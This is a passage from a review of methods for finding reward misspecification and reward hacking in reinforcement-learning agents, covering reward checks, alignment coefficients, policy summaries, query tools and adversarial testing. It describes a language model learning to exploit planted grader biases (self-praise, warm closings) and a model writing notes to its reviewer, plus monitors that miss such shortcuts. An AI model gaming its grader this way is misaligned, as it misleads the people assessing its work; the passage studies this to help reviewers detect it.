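Designers usually look for such flaws by training an agent, watching it and adjusting the reward. In a separate survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. But an agent's behaviour also depends on how it learns. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the real task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had almost no correlation with the old one (0.07).

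Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them tried a reward that later scored 138,092 on the real task with one algorithm, but submitted another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. A reviewer who judges a reward by only one trained agent may therefore reject a good reward or approve a bad one.

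### Can non-experts write and read rewards?

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested people recruited online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They described the behaviour in each video both as a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and as a reward (a table of points for taking an action when a fact was true).

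The researchers expected goals to be easier, but participants got 21 of 45 rewards right and only 8 of 45 goals. The most common mistake with goals was to include something that was true only along the way, such as the robot holding the suitcase it later put down. When new videos highlighted facts that stopped being true, five other participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. The original gap was therefore probably due more to how people understood the goal lists than to a talent for writing rewards. Participants still found rewards harder, taking 149 seconds on average, compared with 82 for goals, and reporting a higher workload.

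In a task closer to a reviewer's job, another 15 people read a goal or a reward and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. This is encouraging, but each task had only six or seven facts, actions always had the same effect, and the agents could not get stuck in loops. The study therefore could not test whether people notice that an agent might collect the same points repeatedly, which many of the experts in Hungry Thirsty overlooked.

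### Eight checks for a driving reward

Reviewers can also test a reward without training anything, by calculating what it would assign to particular trajectories. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks and applied them to 19 published studies of self-driving agents, ten of them in detail. Failing any of the first four checks reveals a problem with the reward, while failing any of the others is a reason to examine it more closely.

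| Check | Question for the reviewer | Result for the published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a style of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, instead of a result? | 13 of 19 clearly included shaping |
| Order of preference | Does a clearly worse trajectory score higher than a better one? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How often could the car crash before staying parked scored higher? | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
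| Loopholes | Does a trained agent's bad habit raise its score? | One known case, a racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward omit a result that people care about, such as passengers' comfort? | Not counted |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count one result twice, such as damage under both collisions and repair costs? | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until their agent behaved well? | All 8 whose designers described the process |
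| Incomplete description | Did the designers leave out the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions that end a run? | 9 of 10 left something out |

The second check takes only a few lines of arithmetic. One of the rewards, from the paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point for every metre of progress towards the destination and 0.05 points for every km/h gained in speed. It deducts up to 0.00002 points for collision damage, and up to 2 points each for moving onto the pavement and into the opposite lane.

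Suppose the destination is 1,000 metres away. A car that stays parked scores 0. A car that drives 500 metres in its own lane and then has the worst possible crash scores about 500, plus a point or two if it was still moving fast when the run ended. The crash subtracts only 0.00002 points, the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre, so the car that crashes still scores about 500 points more than the parked one.

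Raising the penalty to 600 points would fix this comparison, because the crashed car would score −100. But the reward would still be far too lenient. A successful trip scores 1,000 and staying parked scores 0, so parking would be the better choice only if the car crashed on more than ten of every eleven trips.

This break-even rate is the third check. Knox and colleagues call it an *indifference point* and convert it into kilometres per collision. The eleven trips in the example cover 6 kilometres and include ten crashes, which gives 0.6 kilometres per collision. If a car earns 1 point per metre and loses C points in a crash, it breaks even at one crash every C metres. To demand a million kilometres between crashes, the designers would need a penalty of a billion points.

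The strictest of the nine rewards would still approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

One practical argument for low crash penalties is that an untrained driving agent crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty could teach it to stay parked. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting with a better policy or raising the penalty gradually as the agent improves. The designers would write down the realistic penalty from the start and treat the lower one as a temporary training aid. A reviewer could then check the final reward separately from the aid.

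The loophole check needs a trained agent. The reviewer takes a run that contains a bad habit, changes as little as possible to remove the habit, and scores both versions with the reward function. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the habit. Because the two versions are otherwise nearly identical, the good one cannot score lower just because it was clumsy in other ways.

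These checks rely on the reviewer to think of the right trajectories. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that checking by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour is impractical for a task as complex as driving. It calls for automatic validation, perhaps starting with programs that generate dangerous traffic situations. Such programs would supply more situations to check, but someone would still have to decide which outcomes are better.

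### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison of trajectories into a single number, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks a set of trajectories from best to worst. The reward function gives each trajectory a total score, which produces a second ranking. The coefficient measures how closely the two agree:

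σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

In one of their examples, a car scores 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The coefficient can also cover gambles by using each gamble's average score. A trip with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

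Suppose a person ranks the safe trip first, then staying parked, the risky trip and the crash. Four options make six pairs. The reward agrees with the person on five of them but scores the risky trip above staying parked, so P = 5, Q = 1 and σ = 4/6, or 0.67. Raising the penalty for a crash improves the agreement:

| Score for a crash | Average score for the risky trip | Order under the reward | σ |
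|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | Safe, risky, parked, crash | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | Safe, then risky and parked tied, then crash | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | Safe, parked, risky, crash | 1.00 |

The coefficient can be computed without writing down the true reward, and it ignores some harmless changes. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. *Potential-based shaping*, a safe way to guide a learning agent, also preserves the ranking among trajectories that start in the same situation. The designer gives every situation s a value Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over an endless run, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation, so all trajectories with the same start gain or lose the same amount. The points for targets in the boat race do not cancel this way, so the agent can keep gaining reward by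 circling.

In one study, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners had to choose rewards for Hungry Thirsty that matched an expert's preferences. When they could see the coefficient, they chose rewards that produced good policies 41% more often than when they saw only the reward functions. They also reported a workload 1.5 times lower, and 82% preferred having the coefficient.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) asked people to adjust a reward. Agents trained on the resulting rewards reached a landing pad 63% of the time if the person adjusting the reward had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the real benefit could be much smaller or larger.

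A high coefficient can still be misleading. It gives every pair of trajectories equal weight, so misranking two similar parking manoeuvres lowers it as much as ranking a crash above a safe trip. It also covers only the trajectories that someone ranked. If the designers of the boat race had ranked a fast finish, a slow finish and an early crash, the points for targets might have matched their ranking perfectly. They would have found the flaw only by including a boat circling in a lagoon, a behaviour nobody had thought of.

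### Correcting the reward between rounds of training

Training can supply the trajectories that nobody thought of. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, propose a method called ITERS that lets a reviewer correct a reward as its effects appear. It repeats these steps:

1. Train the agent for a fixed period, such as 10,000 steps.
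2. Show the reviewer the ten trajectories that score highest under the current reward.
3. Let the reviewer mark the start and end of any bad stretch and give a reason. The reason can be a feature of the situation (the car's speed), an action (changing lanes) or a rule (more than five orders in a week).
4. Create 10,000 variations of each marked stretch, keeping what the reviewer said was important and randomising the rest.
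5. Train a second neural network on these variations to predict how often the reviewer has marked behaviour like this.
6. Add its output to the reward as a penalty and resume training.

Choosing the highest-scoring trajectories for review makes sense because reward hacking should be among them. Giving a reason for marking a trajectory saves the reviewer work. For example, if a reviewer marks a car for weaving between lanes, variations of that trajectory change the surrounding traffic but keep the weaving, so the network can learn that traffic was not the problem.

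The new reward at step t is

r_t = R_env(s_t, a_t) + λR_s(the most recent steps),

where R_env is the original reward, R_s is the learned penalty and λ controls how much the penalty counts. Repeatedly marking the same behaviour makes the penalty larger.

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three flawed rewards. In a five-by-five grid, the agent received 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 point for each step forward but none for turning on the spot, so it learned to turn forever. A highway reward had no penalty for changing lanes, and a reward for ordering a shop's stock left out the cost of deliveries.

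With a suitable λ, the corrected agents behaved about as well as agents trained on the true reward. This took an average of 3 marked trajectories in the grid, 4.34 in the shop and 123.33 on the highway. The highway needed more because a car can weave between lanes in many ways. The results depended heavily on λ. On the highway, values of 0.5 and 1 failed to reduce lane changes enough within 50 rounds, while 2 succeeded. In the grid, 0.2 worked less well than 0.1, possibly because the stronger penalty also discouraged good actions.

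In these tests, a program rather than a person marked the bad behaviour, using a fixed rule such as more than two lane changes in five steps. Its feedback was consistent throughout, and its reasons were always correct. The results therefore show that ITERS can use accurate feedback, but a human reviewer might need to mark many more trajectories, and ITERS would copy any mistaken reason into thousands of variations.

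### Finding when a shortcut began

A reviewer who discovers a problem late in training also needs to know when it started. When Anthropic's model began writing notes to "the reviewer", staff could resume training from an earlier checkpoint only because they could tell which checkpoints came before the behaviour. The start is harder to find when the misbehaviour spreads gradually or looks like good work.

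In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking in language models. In rubric-based training, a second model grades each answer against a written list of criteria. The grader may also favour features that aren't on the list, such as length, and the trained model can learn to exploit these biases. In ordinary training nobody knows exactly what the biases are, so the researchers planted known ones. One grader gave an ordinary grade between 0 and 1. Another added 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a warm closing phrase, praise for itself or a particular layout.

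The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the combined score, using either general instructions or medical questions. The model learned the shortcut in six of the eight runs. On a medical benchmark, the model that had learned to praise itself scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the planted preference.

The researchers measured the average gap between the combined score and the ordinary grade, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained each shortcut. They dated the start of a shortcut to the first training step at which both measurements passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result for each shortcut, which ranged from step 68 for warm closing phrases on medical questions to step 478 for self-praise on general instructions. For the layout shortcut, the different thresholds gave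 starting points from step 301 to step 443, so it may be unrealistic to expect a single starting point.

The model tended to exploit shortcuts sooner when they already accompanied good answers. In the first 60 steps of the medical runs, warm closings were about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, while self-praise was much more common in unsuccessful ones. The model did not exploit self-praise in these runs until step 460. The pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests that reviewers should look early for habits that seem harmless or even helpful.

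Real reviewers have no separate ordinary grade, so they have to work from the answers and the combined score. They can learn little from a single answer. Ending with "feel free to ask" is polite, for example, but it becomes suspicious when it is rare at one checkpoint and appears in nearly every answer 100 steps later.

Wang and colleagues compared automated detectors under these conditions. A monitor that judged three answers from each of 16 training steps, one step at a time, missed the shortcut in three of the six runs. Showing it the scores did not help. An AI agent that could search back and forth between checkpoints found the shortcut in all six runs, with errors totalling 120 steps.

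During development, a version of this agent with a different underlying model looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints. It correctly concluded that the model being trained had learned a shortcut, but dated the shortcut to step 631 when it had begun around step 116. A team that trusted this date could have gone back to a checkpoint that already included about 500 steps of bad training.

From the successful searches, Wang and colleagues derive advice for human auditors:

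- Identify a possible shortcut, then measure how common it is at widely spaced checkpoints.
- Find the interval in which it rises, and examine more checkpoints there.
- Report evidence from before the rise, during it and afterwards, including evidence that the behaviour continued to earn high scores.

Suppose an auditor finds a phrase in 2% of answers at step 100, 3% at step 200 and 45% at step 300. The sharp rise came between steps 200 and 300, so the auditor would next read checkpoints from that interval, starting with step 250 to halve it. Reading more answers from the end of training would only confirm that the phrase is common.

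People can at least recognise a shortcut once they know what to look for. Five of the researchers independently rated 120 answers as showing no shortcut, a weak one or a dominant one, without knowing when in training the answers came from. Pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. The raters worked from a definition of each shortcut, so the study did not test whether people could discover an unknown one. It also did not test whether the advice helps people tell when in training a shortcut began.

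### Faults in the training code

Sometimes the reward is fine and the mistake is in the program that trains the agent. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that monitors training for signs of such faults and suggests likely causes. For example, it warns if the agent stops exploring too soon, which could help a supervisor work out why an agent keeps falling into a pit before it finds the goal.

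RLExplorer correctly diagnosed 10 of 12 real faults taken from Stack Overflow questions. The researchers also planted five faults in a small program and asked 15 practitioners to find them. Participants found an average of 0.87 faults in 15 minutes by hand, then 3.13 in 10 minutes with RLExplorer. This comparison is biased towards the tool because everyone worked by hand first and so knew the program better when they started using RLExplorer. The researchers had also marked where the faults were, which made the task easier than ordinary debugging.

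A wrong reward can produce the symptoms that RLExplorer warns about. The tool flags agents that keep returning to the same situations, and suggests that they may be stuck and need to explore more. The circling boat could trigger this warning, but more exploration would not help it. Before following the suggestion, a developer can check for a wrong reward by comparing the agent's score with that of a good run.

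## Choosing which behaviour a reviewer sees

A reviewer can compare the agent's score with that of a good run only after noticing that something is wrong. Almost any recording of the boat would have shown the problem, but rarer misbehaviour is easier to miss. Nobody can watch everything an agent does, so the choice of recordings limits what a reviewer can find.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a fault appears in 1% of an agent's runs. A reviewer who watches ten randomly chosen runs has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, because the chance that all ten lack it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For a 95% chance, the reviewer needs to watch 299 runs, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. If each run lasts two minutes, that is about ten hours of video.

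| Share of runs with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs | In 50 runs | In 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 2,995 |

The same calculation also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a reviewer sees no failures in n runs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher rate, the reviewer would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing a failure, so the upper 95% bound is about 3/n.

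After 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. After ten clean runs, it is 26% (the approximation 3/n, where n is the number of runs, gives 30% because it is less accurate for small n). Even 3,000 clean runs are compatible with one failure in a thousand, which would mean 1,000 failures a day for an agent that does a million tasks a day.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every failure. A reviewer who overlooks half of them needs 598 runs instead of 299. They also assume that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's eventual use. In CoinRun's training levels the coin was always at the far end, so a reviewer could have watched thousands of them without learning that the agent would ignore a coin placed elsewhere.

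Reviewers can improve their chances of finding misbehaviour by looking where it is more likely, for example by first reading the transcripts that an automated detector scores as most suspicious. But a targeted sample no longer shows how common a failure is, so a reviewer who also needs to know that has to set aside some time for randomly chosen runs.

### Clips of the highest-stakes moments

Most of a long recording is uninformative. A self-driving car may spend an hour in a traffic jam, and a reviewer who watches all of it may no longer be paying attention when something happens. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) proposed an algorithm that automatically picks out a few important moments. The result is a *policy summary*, a short selection of behaviour that should convey how the agent acts in general.

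The algorithm scores the importance of a situation s using the agent's own Q-values:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

This is the value of the best available action minus the value of the worst. A large difference means the agent estimates that a wrong choice would greatly reduce future reward.

The following Q-values for a self-driving car are invented:

| Situation | Brake | Keep going | Change lane | Importance |
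|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 88 | 90 | 89 | 90 − 88 = 2 |
| Motorway exit ahead, in the next lane | 60 | 62 | 85 | 85 − 60 = 25 |
| Pedestrian stepping into the road | 80 | −100 | 20 | 80 − (−100) = 180 |

If the summary has room for one clip, it shows the pedestrian. If it has room for two, it also shows the exit.

The full algorithm works through simulated runs as they happen:

1. Let the agent act, and calculate the importance of each situation it meets.
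2. If the summary still has room, add the situation. If it is full, add the situation only if it is more important than the least important one already there, and remove that one.
3. Save the moments before and after the situation as well, so that the viewer can follow what is going on.
4. Ignore the next stretch of the run, so that clips do not overlap.
5. Repeat until the simulations are finished.

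Amir and Amir used 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 steps each, including ten steps after the important situation. Because the most important situations are often alike, they also tested a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares each new situation with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one only if the new situation is more important. A less important clip can therefore stay in the summary if it is different from the others.

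The researchers tested the summaries on three agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, a game about eating pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people recruited online watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose which agent should play on their behalf. They earned a bonus for choosing the better one.

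The odds of a correct choice were 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with the first five clips of the agent's play, and 2.4 times higher than with five random clips. If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, for example, they would do so about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The opening clips were particularly misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early on. Reviewers who watch an agent from the beginning until they run out of time are doing much the same as people who see only the opening clips.

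In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again beat random clips. The more diverse variant did better still on the hardest comparison, between agents with 200 and 400 games of training. People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy in both experiments. In the second, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may not realise what it leaves out.

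### When the agent's values are wrong

The Pac-Man agents differed in how much they had trained, and a higher score meant better play, so the experiments do not show that HIGHLIGHTS helps people find a wrong reward. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because its importance score depends on the agent's own estimates.

Suppose a second car is trained with a reward that ignores pedestrians. When someone steps into the road, its Q-values might be 80 for braking, 84 for keeping going and 82 for changing lane. The importance is then only 4, so a one-clip summary omits the car's failure to brake and shows the reviewer a competent lane change at the motorway exit.

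The same thing can happen if the reward is right but the agent has not learned how bad a collision is. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise the situations people would consider important. They suggest combining the values of several agents, which could help if another agent has learned about the danger. But if they all trained on the same wrong reward, they are likely to miss the same dangers.

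The score can also be high for uninteresting reasons. A car on a bridge could drive over the edge at any moment, so every moment on the bridge looks important even if no trained agent would do this. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example from a small version of Pac-Man, where the score selected positions right next to food. Whether the player eats the food or moves away makes a large difference, but nobody would expect the player to need guidance there.

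Summaries can make two agents look similar even when one is much better, because the agents may act alike in the situations that rank as important for both and differ greatly elsewhere. *I Don't Think So* (2021) proposes choosing situations in which the two agents would choose different actions. This would suit a developer who wants to know what changed between checkpoints. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines the summary clips with a breakdown of the agent's expected reward into its components.

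### Other reasons to show a moment

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, select moments for several reasons besides high stakes:

| What the clips show | How the program finds it | What it can tell a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and infrequent situations | Counts how often the agent has been in each situation | Typical behaviour, and places the agent has hardly explored |
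| Certain and uncertain choices | Measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available actions | What the agent has learned well, and where it may need more training |
| Maxima and minima | Finds situations that the agent values at least as highly as anything that can follow, or no more highly | What the agent has learned to seek and to avoid |
| Sequences | Finds the most likely path from a minimum to a maximum | How the agent gets out of difficulty |

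The measure of uncertainty is −Σ p ln p / ln N, where N is the number of actions and p is the share of the time the agent chooses each one. With four actions, it is 0 if the agent always does the same thing, 0.5 if it divides its choices equally between two, and 1 if it uses all four equally. Neither this measure nor the visit counts use Q-values, so the car that ignores pedestrians could still appear in a clip of infrequent situations if it had met a pedestrian at least once.

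Sequeira and Gervasio tested the clips with Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on floating logs to reach a lilypad. They built one good agent and two flawed ones. The first flawed agent could see cars from too far away, which made it overcautious. The second, called "fear-water", had a badly chosen reward. Reaching a lilypad earned 5,000 points and most deaths carried a 200-point penalty, but this agent lost 10,000 points for dying in the river.

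The fear-water agent learned never to jump onto a log. In 2,000 test games, it lost all 6,000 of its lives without reaching a lilypad. Cars hit it 3,604 times, and it ran out of moves the other 2,396 times. The researchers had also made this agent explore less, so the reward may not have been the only cause.

The analysis used answers from 77 people recruited online. Each person watched summaries of all three agents side by side, made with six of 11 methods for choosing clips. The participants thought they were watching human players. They judged where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, how far it could get in the game and whether it needed help.

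No method worked for every agent. People underrated the good agent when they saw only difficult or uncertain moments, and missed weaknesses when they saw only favourable ones. A mixture of frequent and infrequent situations gave a fairly accurate picture overall. Showing one clip of each of six kinds produced low accuracy and the lowest confidence. Half of those clips showed rare or uncertain moments, and Sequeira and Gervasio think the variety confused people.

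The fear-water agent is the closest of the three to a real case of reward misspecification, and none of the 11 methods conveyed its weakness. Viewers thought it needed practice about equally everywhere, but its main problem was jumping onto the logs. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute this to the agent's monotonous behaviour, which gave the program few distinct moments to choose from.

This result is hard to interpret, however, because the scoring used the number of deaths in each region to determine where a player needed practice. The fear-water agent never died in the river because it never entered it, so the scoring penalised anyone who diagnosed the problem correctly. Still, the example illustrates a real difficulty with clips, since they show what an agent does and the important fact here was that the agent never entered the river.

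### Summaries in words

A written summary can describe a pattern across many runs, including things that never happen in them. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to write one. A program first turns each step into text, such as "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left", followed by the agent's action. The language model receives these captions from 50 runs and a description of the task, and summarises the agent's behaviour ten times. The system then selects a summary that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual, because typical ones tend to be vague and unusual ones tend to dwell on particular cases.

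One agent could see only a small area around itself. The summary described it as moving forward until it met an obstacle and keeping to the right-hand wall. Someone watching clips would have to work out this rule themselves.

In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) extended the method to longer games by summarising parts of the record and then summarising the summaries. They asked graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning to watch two minutes of video per agent and write their own summaries. With partial matches counted as half, the language model's summaries covered an average of 84% of the students' points, and the students accepted an average of 84% of the model's points. All the students rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls".

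These figures, which Admoni and colleagues call recall and precision, do not measure recall of real faults, because the experts could not list a fault that did not appear in the two minutes of video. The language model had more material, but a fault that appears in 1% of runs has only a 39% chance of appearing in a set of 50. The captions must also mention the fault. If the program that describes the boat race leaves out fire, the summary cannot include it.

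In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred written summaries to clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV for understanding an agent's behaviour. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three videos, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary for any of the three agents. For one agent, people who read the text were nevertheless more confident.

Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model never had access to the policy's neural network, so its explanations are guesses based on the same behaviour that a person could watch. The task description could also bias the model towards explanations in which the agent pursues the intended goal. A reviewer can treat each sentence as a hypothesis and look for runs that contradict it.

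### Letting the reviewer ask

When reviewers are given clips or written summaries, someone else has chosen the behaviour they see. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets reviewers request the behaviour they want to see. Its main example is an agent driving on a four-lane highway, shown from above. The reviewer uses drop-down menus to describe how a clip should start and end, and can add a condition on what happens in between. For example, a reviewer could request clips in which the agent starts in lane 1 behind another car, finishes in lane 4 and at some point is no longer behind a car.

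The system translates the query into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded runs for stretches that satisfy it. An expert first has to define the menu terms, such as "lane 1" and "behind". The search takes about a fifth of a second. In a first study, 38 people with no training in logic matched queries to clips and descriptions. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions, and most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

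The second study tested whether queries help people find a fault. Amitai and colleagues built agents that drove normally until a particular event, the trigger, occurred and then switched to a different policy. Participants had to identify the trigger. The participants were 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT and five used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The HIGHLIGHTS group could move back and forth through 40 clips in order of importance but could not request others. Each participant thought aloud in a session of about 45 minutes with one of the researchers.

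In the first of the sessions' three tasks, participants chose from four options the trigger after which the agent began to favour the top lane. All eight ASQ-IT users found it by querying the options, and six recognised it as soon as they saw the clips. The HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for a relevant clip to come up, and mostly chose the option they had seen most often.

The other two tasks used an agent that started trying to hit other cars when it was in lane 2 with another car below it on the screen. Participants watched two videos of the change, heard what the fault was and suggested possible triggers. They then used their system to test these ideas and gave a single final answer. An exact final answer earned 3 points, a partly correct one 1 point and an unrelated one nothing. Participants earned 2 points if they named the exact trigger among several suggestions before the final answer.

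| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested the exact trigger after two videos | 2 | 4 |
| Average score at that point | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average number of clips watched while testing ideas | 30 | 47 |
| Gave the exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |

One ASQ-IT user suspected the correct trigger and first asked for clips with the agent in lane 2 above another car. In those clips, the agent seemed to lose control. The user then asked for clips with the agent above a car in any lane, and tested whether lane 2 alone was enough, before settling on the combination. Another user first thought the agent was speeding up to catch other cars, but found the correct trigger after nine queries and 72 clips.

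The HIGHLIGHTS users could not run such tests. Three of the five rejected the correct trigger in favour of a more general one. They also complained that clips often showed the moments just before a crash without the event that caused it. One said that "watching the same behavior again and again" would not help, because the task was to refute a hypothesis.

These observations plausibly explain why queries should help, but the numbers are weak evidence that they do. Five of the 13 people found the exact trigger. If the choice of system made no difference, at least four of those five would have been in the larger ASQ-IT group about 32% of the time. The HIGHLIGHTS group also started with better guesses, so it had less room to improve. Part of its decline comes from the scoring, since a person with 2 points had to move to 3, 1 or 0 when giving a single answer.

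The task also suited ASQ-IT because its menus let users specify the trigger exactly. A fault that depended on the agent's speed would have been harder to find, as the menus did not include speed. Participants knew that the agent was faulty and, in the last two tasks, what the fault looked like, so the study tested diagnosis, not detection. One ASQ-IT user still became more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

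Queries could still help with detection if reviewers search for the behaviour they want from the agent. A query for clips that end on a lilypad would find nothing from the fear-water agent, and a query for clips that end at the finishing line would find nothing from the boat. An empty result would show that the wanted behaviour is missing from the recorded runs, which individual clips cannot show. The reviewer would then need to check that the library contains enough runs, since an empty result from ten runs means little.

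### Searching for situations that provoke failure

If a dangerous situation never arises in the recorded runs, no method of selecting runs will show how the agent handles it, but a tester can create the situation instead. Suppose a car fails on half its trips in fog and never in clear weather, and 2% of trips are foggy. The overall failure rate is 0.5 × 2%, or 1%, so ten random trips have about a 10% chance of including a failure. Ten trips in simulated fog have a 99.9% chance. A tester who knows how common fog is can also calculate the overall failure rate from the rate in fog.

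It is hard for a reviewer to know to test the agent in fog. Uesato and colleagues argued in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) that ordinary testing is so inefficient at finding rare, catastrophic failures that it can create a false sense of safety. They proposed *adversarial testing*, which deliberately looks for situations where the agent will fail.

Amitai and colleagues describe a 2019 system by Rupprecht and colleagues that uses a generative model (a neural network that produces new examples) to create situations that expose an agent's weaknesses. Some of these situations may never occur in practice, so a reviewer has to judge whether a failure matters. In 2020 Alamdari, Avni and colleagues developed a method that finds unusual runs matching a person's specification. Avni and the other ASQ-IT researchers say that this method takes considerable manual effort and is hard to apply when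 the agent can be accessed only through a simulator.

An automated search also needs a way to recognise failure, and it would miss reward hacking if it used the agent's reward for this. A search for low scores could find the CoinRun agent running past its coin, but it would miss the circling boat, which scores highly. A tester who suspects that the reward is wrong can start with the highest-scoring runs, as ITERS does, or use a separate test of success, such as whether the boat crossed the finishing line.

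## Explaining an agent's choices to reveal its aims and blind spots

Recordings and test situations show what an agent does, but reviewers still have to work out why. Explanation methods add information from the agent's computations, such as how much reward it predicts or which parts of the screen affect its choice. This could help when an agent has the wrong aim, as the boat did, or a blind spot, meaning that it ignores something important in its surroundings.

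### Reward decomposition

A Q-value is a single total, so it hides the agent's priorities. *Reward decomposition* keeps the parts separate. The designers write the reward as a sum of components, and the agent learns a separate Q-value, Q_c, for each component c. It then chooses the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The following values are invented. A car is in the right-hand lane behind a slow lorry, and it receives reward for speed and for keeping to that lane.

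| Action | Speed | Lane-keeping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Overtake | 35 | 12 | 47 |

A reviewer sees the numbers as coloured bars. These show that the agent gives up 18 points of lane-keeping to gain 23 points of speed by overtaking, while the totals show only that it slightly prefers to overtake. If the designers wanted a car that rarely leaves its lane, this trade suggests that the reward for speed is too high. There is no bar for collisions, so a careful reviewer might also notice that the reward leaves them out. For the boat, the bars would have shown all 2,400 points for entering the lagoon under "targets" and none under "finishing the race".

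Septon, Huber and colleagues tested the bars in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained agents with different priorities in two games. On a simulated highway, agents earned points for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the rightmost lane. "Fast and Furious" earned 8, 5 and 1 points for these, in that order, while "The Good Citizen" earned 1, 3 and 8. In Ms. Pac-Man, one agent favoured ordinary pills, another favoured power pills, and the third favoured the ghosts that turn blue and edible after the player eats a power pill.

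Participants saw eight highway scenes or five Ms. Pac-Man scenes for each agent. For each pair of reward components, they judged which one the agent prioritised or whether the agent was indifferent. Some participants saw scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and others saw randomly sampled scenes. Within each group, some saw still images with bars and others saw short videos without them. After screening, 127 participants remained for the highway and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man.

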